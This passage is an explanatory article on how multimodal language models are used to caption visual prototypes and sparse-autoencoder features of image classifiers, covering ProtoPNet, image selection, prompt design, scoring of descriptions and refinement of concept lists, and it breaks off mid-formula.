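# Describing visual prototypes in words with multimodal language models, and how far the descriptions can be trusted

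## What is a visual prototype, and why does it need a description in words?

A visual prototype is a feature that a vision model has learned, shown to people through the image patches that match it most strongly. A patch is a small region of an image, either cropped out or highlighted in place. Some image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes such as bird species, decide by scoring how well each prototype matches some part of the photograph and adding up the scores. A viewer can see the patches behind a decision but still has to work out what each one stands for. Several research groups now give the patches to a language model that accepts images and use it to label each prototype with a short phrase, such as "black-tipped tail". An auditor, who judges whether a model is fit for use from evidence about how it works, can then read a list of phrases.

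### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known classifier of this kind, ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), in *This Looks Like That* (2018), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They based the classifier on the way a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

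The photograph enters at 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional neural network, then the standard tool for image recognition, turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, here a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, that summarises one part of the photograph (nominally a block of 32 by 32 pixels). A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

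log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The score is close to zero for a distant cell and grows as the distance shrinks. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts, so the result measures how strongly the feature appears anywhere in the photograph. A final linear layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and sums the products for each class. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototypical woodpecker head and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. Together with the scores from the class's other prototypes, these gave the correct species the highest total.

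Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. The training photographs are labelled only by species, not by parts such as beaks or wings. Training rewards the network when every photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another.

At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers. To give it a picture, Chen and colleagues "project" it by replacing the prototype vector with the nearest cell vector from the training photographs of the same class. The prototype is now identical to the vector of a real patch, so that patch can represent it. To show the patch, they enlarge the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the training photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. Projection changes the classifier slightly, but Chen and colleagues proved that if the prototypes move only a little, an image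 that the network had classified correctly by a wide enough margin keeps its class.

This openness lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypes. The method has also been used on images other than birds. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained ProtoPNet on mammograms of breast masses and found that its explanations agreed with a radiologist's view. But Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on such models in *This looks like what?* and put the quality and number of the prototypes first among the open problems. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes that people cannot necessarily observe what an individual prototype means, even when the model plainly uses it to reach a decision.

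### What a single patch leaves open

Suppose the picture of a prototype shows part of a red wing. From the picture alone, the prototype could represent the colour, the outline of the wing or the texture of the feathers, and its response to a new bird would depend on which of these it represents.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens in practice. They changed the hue, saturation, contrast, shape (by shifting pixels along a wave) or texture (by smoothing) of photographs and measured how much each change lowered a prototype's similarity score. To make the drops comparable, they tuned the five changes so that each moved the network's internal features by the same average amount.

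For one prototype, which shows a webbed red foot, hue mattered most and shape very little, though a viewer would probably guess that it detects web-footed birds. The photographs of other species that scored highest were of birds with red feet. Another prototype looks like a red eye, but the high-scoring photographs shared dark and light stripes around the eye. The white pelican's prototypes look nearly alike to a person, yet on one test photograph the first depended mostly on shape and contrast, two others on hue, and another on texture.

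The method can blur shape when it smooths away texture, as Nauta and colleagues concede. It can also show that texture matters without identifying which texture.

In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), Ma, Zhao and colleagues tried to settle the ambiguity by showing several patches for each prototype. They replaced the single prototype vector with a ball in the same vector space. Every training patch whose vector falls inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them can serve as the prototype's picture. A viewer who sees patches that differ in shape but are all one shade of blue can reasonably conclude that the colour is what matters. The ball must be small enough that its patches have something in common, but large enough to contain at least one. In one setting, a radius of 4.0 left only 61 usable prototypes and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5%, while a radius of 4.5 left 188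 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Extra patches can overturn the obvious interpretation of a prototype. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ordinary ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat, the mark that separates males from females. The modified network displayed several patches, which had red or grey throats but shared a grey head and the transition from the head to a white breast.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether this helps people. They showed test-takers the visual explanations for a classifier's two top-ranked classes and asked them to pick the class the classifier had chosen. People who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1% of the time, against 51.5% for people who saw one, where chance was 50%. A single patch was therefore almost no use for this task, and several patches helped only modestly. The test did not check whether anyone could name the feature.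 Elhadri and colleagues likewise object that the method still leaves the viewer to infer what the patches have in common. Ma and colleagues accept this and suggest using models that combine vision and language to make the meaning explicit. They also warn that some features may have no words, such as a type of breast tissue that radiologists recognise but have no term for.

### Sparse autoencoders and the move to thousands of features

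ProtoPNet must be built with a prototype layer, which most image classifiers lack. Researchers can extract features similar to prototypes from an ordinary network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the first one's internal activity using only a few features at a time from a large set. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), SAEs became common in language model research before spreading to vision, where their features correspond to object parts, textures and other attributes.

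Researchers take this detour because a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. The SAE receives the classifier's activity for an image, a vector **a**. It converts **a** into a hidden vector **h**, which usually has more entries than **a**, then reconstructs **a** from **h**. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of **h**. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so only a few features are active for each image. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing. Every feature also has a direction in the classifier's vector space, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active.

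Such a direction serves as a prototype, and its pictures are the images that activate it most. In an SAE with thousands of features described in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the images that most strongly activate feature 3067 show birds with a white throat and black eyes. An SAE that works on separate regions of an image can also show where a feature appears. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) turns the activity in each region into a rough mask over the part of the image where the feature is present.

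Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, an SAE's features play no part in how the classifier originally reaches its answer. Chen and colleagues had already raised a version of this objection to prototypes that researchers find by searching for whatever activates a finished network. De Santis and colleagues partly answer it by running the classifier on the SAE's reconstruction and discarding rarely active features only while the classifier's performance on that reconstruction stays within about 1% of what it was. This shows that the remaining features together carry what the classifier needs, but it doesn't show what any one of them means.

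The other change is in the number of concepts. De Santis and colleagues ended up with 278 for the bird photographs, 73 for a set of skin-lesion images and 2,648 for ImageNet, a general collection with 1,000 classes, even though they had deliberately kept their SAEs small. The hidden layer of an SAE can exceed 100,000 units, and *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) calls it infeasible to match each unit to a concept by hand. At ten images per unit, someone would have to look through a million images.

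Words are much easier to handle at this scale. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) lists what the people responsible for a model want to do with its features. A developer may want to search for a concept by typing it, or to compare what two versions of a model have learned. An auditor in medicine may want to know whether a melanoma classifier uses dermatologists' criteria or depends on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not what the label means. Choi and Lim found a likely source of a shortcut in ImageNet, where about 75% of the images labeled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. A classifier could do well on those images by detecting sand. An auditor who can search several thousand descriptions for "beach" will find a feature that detects beaches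 in seconds, provided that the feature has a description and the description is correct.

### The models that supply the words

One way to find the words is to use CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, that output vectors in the same space. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts, so the angle between two vectors indicates how well a phrase fits a picture. Dreyer and colleagues name a feature by averaging the CLIP vectors of its example patches and taking the closest phrase from a list, or no phrase if none is close enough. The list has to be prepared in advance because CLIP can only rank existing phrases.

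A multimodal language model can write new descriptions, and a model used this way is called a captioner. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides multimodal language models into three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. In LLaVA, an openly documented example from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the vision encoder is the image half of CLIP, which outputs a grid of feature vectors. The connector, a single trainable matrix, converts each of these into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted vectors along with the words of a question and writes its answer. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small multi-layer network, and *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) describes the same three-part design in the later Qwen2-VL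 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Recent work on SAE features often uses a commercial captioner, such as GPT-4o (Choi and Lim) or GPT-4.1 (De Santis and colleagues).

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) introduces words earlier. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a two-stage classifier. The first stage scores concepts that people can understand, and the second, usually a simple linear layer, predicts the class from those scores alone. In the original form, people choose the concepts and label training images with them. A user can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. For example, De Santis and colleagues' CBM misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that score to zero gave the correct diagnosis. The concept names can still mislead, however. *Towards Faithful Multimodal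 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a score may carry information its name does not cover, a fault known as leakage.

Caption accuracy is whether a description is true of the patch, and faithfulness is whether it states what the classifier responds to. A description can have one without the other, whether the words come before or after training. "Webbed foot" would have been an accurate description of the patch that Nauta and colleagues examined, but an unfaithful one, because the network was responding mainly to the red. De Santis and colleagues therefore treat the name that GPT-4.1 gives to an SAE feature as "only a hypothesis". They have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, then train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the SAE's own activity as the score for that name.

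## How does a multimodal language model caption a prototype's image patches?

To name a prototype, researchers send a multimodal language model a few images that match it strongly and ask what those images have in common. The name can depend on which images they send, how much of each they show, whether they add images that do not match, how they word the request and how they handle the reply.

Older methods chose the name from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to Network Dissection (2017), which compared the regions where a neuron was active with hand-drawn outlines of known concepts. CLIP-Dissect (2023) dropped the outlines and used CLIP to match images against a list of words. Schmalwasser and colleagues also use CLIP, and rank 20,000 common English words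 by how well they fit the 100 images or crops that best match a feature. Their method gave "aircraft" for a feature that stood for airplanes, but it also produced some odd names, such as "mating" for a feature that stood for frogs and "inbox" for one whose patches looked white.

### M-CBM's naming step

De Santis and colleagues call their concept bottleneck model M-CBM ("Mechanistic CBM"). Its naming step illustrates the whole procedure because it includes every decision listed above.

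For each SAE feature, the method takes the 10 training images that activate it most and highlights the region responsible. It finds that region using the grid of cells in the classifier's late layers. In the bird classifier, each cell has 512 numbers, and the feature's direction supplies a weight for each number. The weighted average of a cell's numbers, with negative results set to zero, indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

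De Santis and colleagues then add 10 images that do not activate the feature. Five are random images from the dataset, and the other five are those most similar to the activating images. They give GPT-4.1 all 20 and ask for a concise description of what the feature responds to. They forbid class names and repeat the request if the reply contains one. The descriptions include "black mask across eyes" and "white wingbars on gray wings", which their model later used to recognise a great grey shrike.

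This procedure, like the others below, names SAE features or similar directions in a network. It would also work for a ProtoPNet prototype, with the similarity score replacing the feature's activation.

### Scoring a description

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on these choices in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They varied the choices one at a time and scored the resulting descriptions. They worked with SAE features from three sets of images: computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck tumours, and satellite photographs.

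Their measure, Semantic Label Quality (SLQ), is the accuracy with which a reader of the description can predict when the feature is active. The reader is again GPT-4.1. It receives the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and marks each image 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Precision is the share of images marked 1 that really do activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating images that GPT-4.1 marked 1. The main score combines the two:

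SLQ-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guessing would score about 50%. The score varies slightly with the choice of test images, so on the faces only differences above 0.6 percentage points are statistically significant.

To check the measure, Meissen and colleagues trained a simple detector for each of 14 facial attributes, such as eyeglasses and beards, for which they had correct labels. The captioner's descriptions of these detectors scored 85.2% on average, and the correct names scored 88.2%. Most of the descriptions were right, but the captioner called the red lipstick detector "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the dark hair detector "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

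A wrong description can score well if it names something that usually accompanies the right concept, and Meissen and colleagues calculate how well. Suppose that a feature responds to red feet, but the captioner describes it as "webbed feet". Let φ be both the precision and the recall with which the feature tracks red feet. Let *c* be the share of red-footed birds that have webbed feet, and assume that the same share of web-footed birds have red feet. If the feature's mistakes are unrelated to webbing, the wrong description's precision, recall and SLQ-F1 are all about *c* × φ. With *c* = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, that is 0.855. A correct description of a feature that tracks its concept less closely, with φ = 0.855, would get the same score. SLQ can therefore identify a useless description, but it cannot distinguish the right concept from one that usually occurs with it.

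### Choosing the images

The captioner needs more than one example image. When Meissen and colleagues gave it a single example on the face data, its descriptions scored 48.2%, no better than guessing. Eight examples raised the score to 59.3%, and 24 raised it to 60.9%. Scores on the tumour and satellite images started higher, but most of their improvement also came from the first eight examples. M-CBM's use of 10 images is therefore reasonable.

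Meissen and colleagues found that the common practice of giving the captioner only the most strongly activating images produced worse descriptions than drawing images at random from a wider range of activations. On the tumour images, descriptions scored 63.6% with only the most extreme examples and 69.9% with a random draw from above the 40th percentile of the images in which the feature was active. On the satellite images, the scores were 65.0% for the extremes and 71.2% for a draw from above the 50th percentile. On the face images, the best score (65.0%) came from a higher range, above the 80th percentile, and the extremes scored slightly lower.

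Meissen and colleagues give two reasons why the images that activate a feature most strongly can be poor examples to caption. In real data, these images are often outliers. For instance, a feature for pale-stained tissue may respond most to an empty slide, which is pale but contains no tissue. The top images also tend to resemble one another in several ways, which makes it harder for the captioner to identify the resemblance that the feature responds to. Computer-generated faces contain few such outliers, which would explain why high activations worked better on them.

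A feature that can appear anywhere in an image has a separate activation in each patch, and researchers must combine these into one number before they can rank the images. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* averages the activations over all 576 patches of an image, which favours images that the feature fills. An image with an activation of 50 in one patch and zero elsewhere averages 0.087, so it ranks below an image with an activation of 0.1 in every patch. For a small mark such as an eye stripe, the highest activation in any single patch seems a better guide, and ProtoPNet also scores prototypes this way.

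Schmalwasser and colleagues compared both rules on a classifier they had trained on dark cats and light dogs so that it would rely on colour. For the feature that mattered most for "cat", the whole images with the highest average gave "nightlife" as the best word, and the strongest single regions in the dataset gave "ferries". Combining the two rules, by taking the strongest region from each of the images with the highest average, gave "darkness". The researchers judged these words by eye for a few features, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not settle it.

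### Crop, highlight or whole image

Cropping makes the captioner describe only the patch. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that whole images and crops can produce different words for the same feature. For one feature in an animal classifier, whole images gave "underwater" and crops gave "blue". For another, they gave "insects" and "verde" (Spanish for "green"), respectively. Both features came from an early layer, where a network can only combine information from a small area of the image, so the colours are more believable names. A feature from a late layer might well respond to a whole underwater scene, and a crop would hide that.

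Cropping also limits the detail available to the captioner. A ProtoPNet prototype's cell nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel photograph. The captioner LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 by 24 squares, each of which becomes one visual token, the unit that the language model processes in place of a word. If a researcher submits only the cropped cell, the resizing stretches it 10.5 times in each direction. The cell then fills all 576 tokens, but each token covers a square only 1.3 original pixels wide. The enlargement adds no detail, so the captioner receives a blurred patch without the surrounding bird.

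If the researcher leaves the cell in the whole photograph, resizing enlarges it only 1.5 times, to 48 pixels across, so it covers about 12 of the 576 tokens. The captioner can identify the cell as part of a wing, but 98% of its visual input comes from the rest of the photograph.

A multimodal model can sometimes describe a low-resolution image. In *Model-agnostic Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks*, Mehra, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used LLaVA to list recognisable attributes of ships and castles in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. However, those images show entire objects, while a ProtoPNet cell of the same size may show only a few feathers. If the original photograph is larger than 224 pixels, a researcher could also cut the patch from that. This would give the captioner real extra detail, but it might then describe something that the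 classifier could not have detected at its own resolution.

Highlighting a region in place, as M-CBM does, keeps the surroundings visible and shows the captioner where to look, but it can also mislead the captioner into describing the highlighting itself. The Hamburg group's method is closer to cropping. They study an SAE attached to LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the LLaVA family, and black out every patch where the feature is inactive. LLaVA-72B, a much larger model, then captions the top five images.

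Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already used these black masks. The Hamburg group thought the masks remove too much context and tried to restore some of it with text. Each image in their dataset comes with a question and answer, which they included in the request. They then used CLIP to match each feature's images against all the descriptions a method produced. With the added text, the feature's own description ranked first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for the earlier method.

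This probably overstates the benefit. The earlier method produced 1,391 visual descriptions, while the new one produced 470, plus 132 that suited both the images and the text. Each new description was therefore compared with fewer alternatives. On a coarser test, which compared the images with one of six category names such as "object" or "texture", the two methods scored almost the same. The text could also supply words for things that the black paint hides.

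Another way to direct attention is to overlay a heatmap on the image. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* for SAE features that changed when a language model learned to process images. GPT-4o-mini received up to five top examples of each feature and completed the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". One version of the request contained only the images and their text. Another added heatmaps showing which parts of the image were attended to by the attention heads that contributed most to the feature. (Attention heads move information between positions in the model.) Each description was scored by how well GPT-4o-mini could use it to tell new examples of the feature from random ones.

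The heatmaps raised F1 by about 0.2, or 20 percentage points on the scale used above. This is a larger effect than any Meissen and colleagues found, but Batra and colleagues present it as an early result. In the heatmap version, GPT-4o-mini also received heatmaps when it checked the description, so some of the gain may come from an easier check rather than a better description.

Meissen and colleagues could not test crops or highlights, because they took their features from a single vector that summarises the whole image. They did test how to arrange the images in the request. On the faces, one grid of activating images and one grid of non-activating images gave 59.9%, while sending every image separately gave 56.1%. Separate images did better by 1.7 points on both the tumour and the satellite images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that a grid helps when the images line up, as the faces do,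 because the captioner can then compare the same spot across many pictures.

Grid size is also limited, because GPT-4.1 shrinks images larger than 2,048 by 768 pixels, the size of an 8-by-3 grid of 256-pixel images. The model uses one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square, so each image in a full grid gets 64 tokens. A ProtoPNet cell covers one forty-ninth of its photograph, so it would get little more than one token. A large grid of whole photographs is therefore a poor choice for small prototypes.

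### Adding images that do not activate the feature

Ten photographs of red-footed gulls have feet, feathers, sea and sky in common. Photographs that do not activate the feature help to rule some of these out. If those photographs also show gulls by the sea, the feature cannot be responding to the gull or the sea.

This reasoning suggests that the best contrast is an image that resembles the activating ones in everything except the feature, and De Santis and colleagues choose half of their non-activating images for similarity because they want to bring out fine visual differences. Meissen and colleagues tested a related idea. They took the vector of an activating image, lowered the feature in it, and looked for the real image with the nearest vector. The SLQ-F1 scores with GPT-4.1 as the captioner, in percent, were:

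| Non-activating images | Faces | Tumours | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real image | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactual | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random images helped on all three datasets, though the improvement on the tumours was too small to be significant. The nearest real images did worse than no contrast. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images which differ in only one concept are rare. An image similar to one of a red-footed gull may also differ in pose or lighting, and the captioner can describe one of those differences instead of the concept.

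The result is evidence against M-CBM's choice but doesn't refute it, because De Santis and colleagues select similar images in a different way and mix them with random ones. The SLQ score may also undervalue the precise descriptions they want. SLQ tests a description on a random sample of images that don't activate the feature. Even if the feature responds only to one shade of red, "bird with red feet" can separate its images from such a sample, so a description that captured the shade would score little better.

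Since suitable real images are rare, Meissen and colleagues also generated them. A counterfactual, in this context, is an artificial image that differs from another only in the target concept. Let **z** be the vector of an image, **v** the direction of the feature and *a* the feature's current activation, which is the dot product of **v** and **z**. To move the activation to a chosen value *a*\*, they compute a new vector:

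**z**\* = **z** + (*a*\* − *a*) **v** / ‖**v**‖²

The dot product of **v** with the added term is exactly *a*\* − *a*, so the new vector has the activation *a*\*. The part of the vector at right angles to **v** doesn't change. They then turn the new vector into a picture with an image generator they trained for this purpose. They do this twice for each image, once with a high activation and once with a low one, and give the captioner both pictures.

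On faces, this produced the best descriptions in the table. Many facial concepts are local additions, such as glasses or a hat, and it is clear what the same face looks like without them. Concepts in the other two datasets often describe the whole image. If the concept is "open water" and the image shows only water, the generator has to replace the entire picture. The two pictures then differ in so many ways that the counterfactual helps the captioner no more than a random image would. Meissen and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the counterfactual of such a concept would be.

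Generated images also may not contain what the vector specifies. When Meissen and colleagues converted generated faces back into vectors, the average cosine similarity to the intended vector was 0.746, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the generator took about three and a half days on four A100 processors for a single dataset. The advantage of counterfactuals on faces also depended on the captioner. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, counterfactuals scored 64.7%, below the 66.9% for random images.

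Most of the face features (281 of 512) scored below 75% whether the contrast was random images or counterfactuals. Some of them may respond to a mixture that no short phrase describes.

### Wording the request

Meissen and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 for the single visual concept that is present in one group of images and missing in the other. The model must first explain its choice with reference to the examples and then give a short label. The instructions include "Focus on the main concept, not small details". This suits concepts such as hats and open water, but it could work against a bird prototype, which may represent a small detail.

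The Hamburg group instructs LLaVA-72B to focus on the visible regions and describe what they have in common, briefly and without interpretation. The model must ignore any image in which only a few spots are visible. It may use the accompanying text "marginally", to support or refine what it finds in the images. If it finds no meaningful pattern, it must answer that there is no visual concept. This option is valuable because a captioner that must always supply a label will do so even for a feature with no clear meaning.

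The request may also contain the name of the class. Mehra and colleagues used such requests to choose a small, representative part of a training set, not to explain a classifier. In one version, they asked LLaVA to list "distinct visual attributes for this image of" the named class. The name lets the captioner draw on what it has learned about the class from other images and text, instead of only describing what the image shows. For example, if told that a patch comes from a northern cardinal, it can answer "red crest" even if the patch doesn't include the head.

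Mehra and colleagues found that, for their purpose, giving LLaVA images as well as class names helped little. They used LLaVA's attributes to select a tenth of CIFAR-100 and trained a classifier on the selection. The classifier reached 51.9% accuracy when LLaVA had received only the class names and 52.5% when it had also received every training image, compared with 44.8% for a randomly selected tenth. Including the images increased the processing time from five minutes to nine hours. This is indirect evidence about captions, since general knowledge of a class may be enough for such a selection.

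However, the name does not always override the image. LLaVA listed attributes of a ship for some "airplane" images that look more like ships, and it described some "bridge" images as if they were castles. These images clearly conflicted with their labels. A blurred patch of wing would not conflict with the label "airplane", so the name could have much more influence on a prototype's caption.

For that reason, a request for a prototype's caption should leave out the class name. M-CBM's rule applies to the reply and prevents explanations such as "this is a cardinal because it has the concept 'cardinal'", from which an auditor would learn nothing. But GPT-4.1 may still recognise the species in the photographs and describe it from memory, and a phrase can come close to the class name without using it. For example, M-CBM's strongest concept for one photograph of the class "bridegroom" was "bride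 in white wedding dress holding bouquet".

### Reading the reply

Captioners do not reliably follow formatting instructions. Mehra and colleagues asked LLaVA for a comma-separated list and often got duplicate entries, stray brackets or an explanation before the list, which they removed with a short script. Meissen and colleagues request the explanation and the label in separate fields, so that a program can extract the label and a person can still read the reasons. The explanation helps readers spot mistakes, such as a reference to something outside the highlighted region. However, it is still the captioner's account of the images, and contains no information about the classifier beyond what the choice of images conveyed.

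The captioner affects how specific the names are. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a large open model, the names became more generic and were often nearly identical. They also merged duplicates with an open text-embedding model instead of OpenAI's, and the resulting list of concepts was 30% shorter for birds and 48% shorter for skin lesions. The far smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored about as well as GPT-4.1 in Meissen and colleagues' tests on faces. But faces differ in ways that have everyday names, while bird species and skin lesions require finer distinctions, and SLQ does little to penalise names that are too broad. A captioner that does well on hats and glasses may therefore give the same name to several different prototypes of a bird's wing.

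## How do language models turn many captions into one list of concepts?

M-CBM's captioner receives all of a prototype's images at once and returns a single name. In other methods, the captioner describes each image separately, and a text-only language model then identifies what the captions have in common. A network can have thousands of prototypes, so researchers also merge duplicates, discard poor phrases and choose a final set. Together, these steps are called refinement.

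*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) describes PCBM-ReD ("Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model via Representation Decomposition"), a pipeline with most of these steps. It turns CLIP's image encoder into a concept bottleneck model, and its prototypes are the features of an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors.

### From captions to candidate phrases

PCBM-ReD sends each of the 20 images that most activate a feature to the captioner, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with two requests. For birds, the first is to name the species and list every visual feature that leads to that conclusion, and the second is to summarise the bird's appearance in one paragraph without naming the species. Given these requests, Llama may describe the species from memory. The SAE works on a single vector for the whole image, so there is no region to highlight, and only the comparison between images connects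 the captions to the feature.

DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model in this role, then receives the 20 captions in order of activation and must reason about what they have in common and propose ten short phrases. Gong and colleagues tell it to be "as precise and fine-grained as possible", but some of their sample corrections favour broad terms. For instance, they mark "Insects (cockroach, dragonfly, grasshopper)" as wrong and "insects" as right. Unlike M-CBM's captioner, DeepSeek-V3 gets no examples that leave the feature inactive for comparison.

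An invented example shows what these steps can lose. Suppose that a captioner described four images of one prototype like this:

- "A white gull with a black-tipped tail, standing on wet sand."
- "A grey-backed gull whose tail ends in a black band, above shallow water."
- "A tern with a forked, dark-tipped tail, flying over the sea."
- "A mottled brown gull with a dark tail tip, on a beach."

A fair summary would be "gulls and terns with dark-tipped tails at the shore". It omits the forked tail and the brown plumage, which is reasonable because each appears only once. Shortening the summary to candidate phrases might give "black-tipped tail", "tail with a black tip" and "bird at the shore". These phrases change "dark" to "black" and split the tail and the shore into separate concepts. If the prototype responds only when both are present, no phrase on the list conveys that.

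Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025), in *LaVCa*, measured a loss of this kind when describing voxels, the small cubes of brain tissue whose activity a scanner records, rather than classifiers. GPT-4o extracted keywords from captions of the images that were predicted to activate a voxel most, and another program combined the keywords into a sentence. They tested each description by using its similarity to a new image's caption to predict the voxel's response. With five keywords, the predictions correlated with the real responses of four people at 0.218 to 0.306. Using only one keyword lowered the correlations by 11% to 17%.

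The one-keyword version also skipped the sentence-writing step, which may explain part of the drop. In the same study, the composed sentences predicted about as well as the full captions joined end to end. Summarising therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss came from cutting the summary to a single term. A voxel contains many neurons, so describing a single classifier feature with one term might lose less accuracy.

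### Merging duplicates

To find duplicates, researchers convert each phrase into a vector with a text-embedding model and compute the cosine similarity between pairs:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

De Santis and colleagues place each name in a sentence that states the subject, such as bird species, before embedding it, so that the embedding reflects that context. They then merge names whose cosine similarity is above 0.98, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. When two SAE features have the same name, M-CBM rescales their activations and treats them as one unit.

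In the invented example, suppose "black-tipped tail" and "tail with a black tip" have a similarity of 0.985. M-CBM's rule would merge them without losing information. Merging is riskier when the two phrases come from different prototypes. One prototype might respond to dark tail tips on gulls and another to the contrast between any dark patch and the sky. If the captioner labeled both "black-tipped tail", merging would hide that the classifier has two features.

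Other pipelines merge more freely. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) compares phrases using CLIP's text vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, and keeps whichever phrase comes first in the list. Whether an auditor reads "dark-tipped tail" or "black-tipped tail" can therefore depend on the order of the list. Thresholds from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. A loose threshold could also merge phrases that are worded similarly but describe different appearances, such as "black-tipped tail" and "white-tipped tail".

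A language model can also do the merging. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well multimodal models justify their answers, gave GPT-5.4 the whole list in one pass, because a model that sees only part of a list cannot find duplicates elsewhere in it. The final vocabulary had 3,011 concepts.

### Scoring and filtering

PCBM-ReD has no separate merging step. DeepSeek-V3 rates the candidates from 1 to 10, ten at a time, and Gong and colleagues keep those that score above 6. Their instructions define a good concept as one that describes detailed characteristics, distinguishes between classes and can be identified by eye. They also tell the model to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated background. (The printed instructions ask for "subjective" features and warn against "objective evaluation", presumably the reverse of what was meant.)

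At this stage DeepSeek-V3 has neither the images nor the feature's activations, so its ratings reflect how suitable a phrase sounds for the task and give no evidence about the feature. It also writes its scores before its reasons, so the reasoning cannot improve the scores.

In Gong and colleagues' example, "white bellies" scores 8 and "aquatic environment" scores 3. By the same standard, the invented "black-tipped tail" would pass and become the final phrase, while "bird at the shore", the only other thing all four captions had in common, would be dropped.

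Many pipelines filter with fixed rules instead. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a common set of rules that removes phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases with similarity above 0.85 to a class name, and phrases with similarity above 0.9 to a phrase already kept. On CIFAR-100, these rules cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49. For the *VIGOR* vocabulary, three language models from different companies voted on each concept, and concepts with at least two votes were kept. Voting reduces the influence of one model's quirks, but it doesn't help if all three models reject background concepts as irrelevant.

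A filter can also use data from images. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a score for how concentrated the concepts' activations are on a set of images, and tests it on a list of bird attributes in which one phrase in four was a random word. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed using the score, against 13.7% of those removed at random. This comparison is hard to interpret because random removal should have given about 25%. Either way, the filter is of little use, since most of the concepts it removed were real attributes.

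LaVCa's filter is closer to what an auditor needs, because it keeps keywords that match the thing being described, even if they sound irrelevant. Matsuyama and colleagues compare each keyword's CLIP vector with the weights that predict the voxel's activity, and drop keywords that fit those weights poorly. The same test would work for an SAE feature of CLIP, because the feature's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors.

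### Choosing the final set

Ten candidates for each of several thousand features leave a long list even after filtering. PCBM-ReD shortens it by keeping the phrases whose CLIP text vectors can best rebuild the image vectors. Gong and colleagues write the aim as

min over *C* of Σᵢ min over **β**ᵢ of ‖**I**ᵢ − **R**(*C*)ᵀ**β**ᵢ‖²

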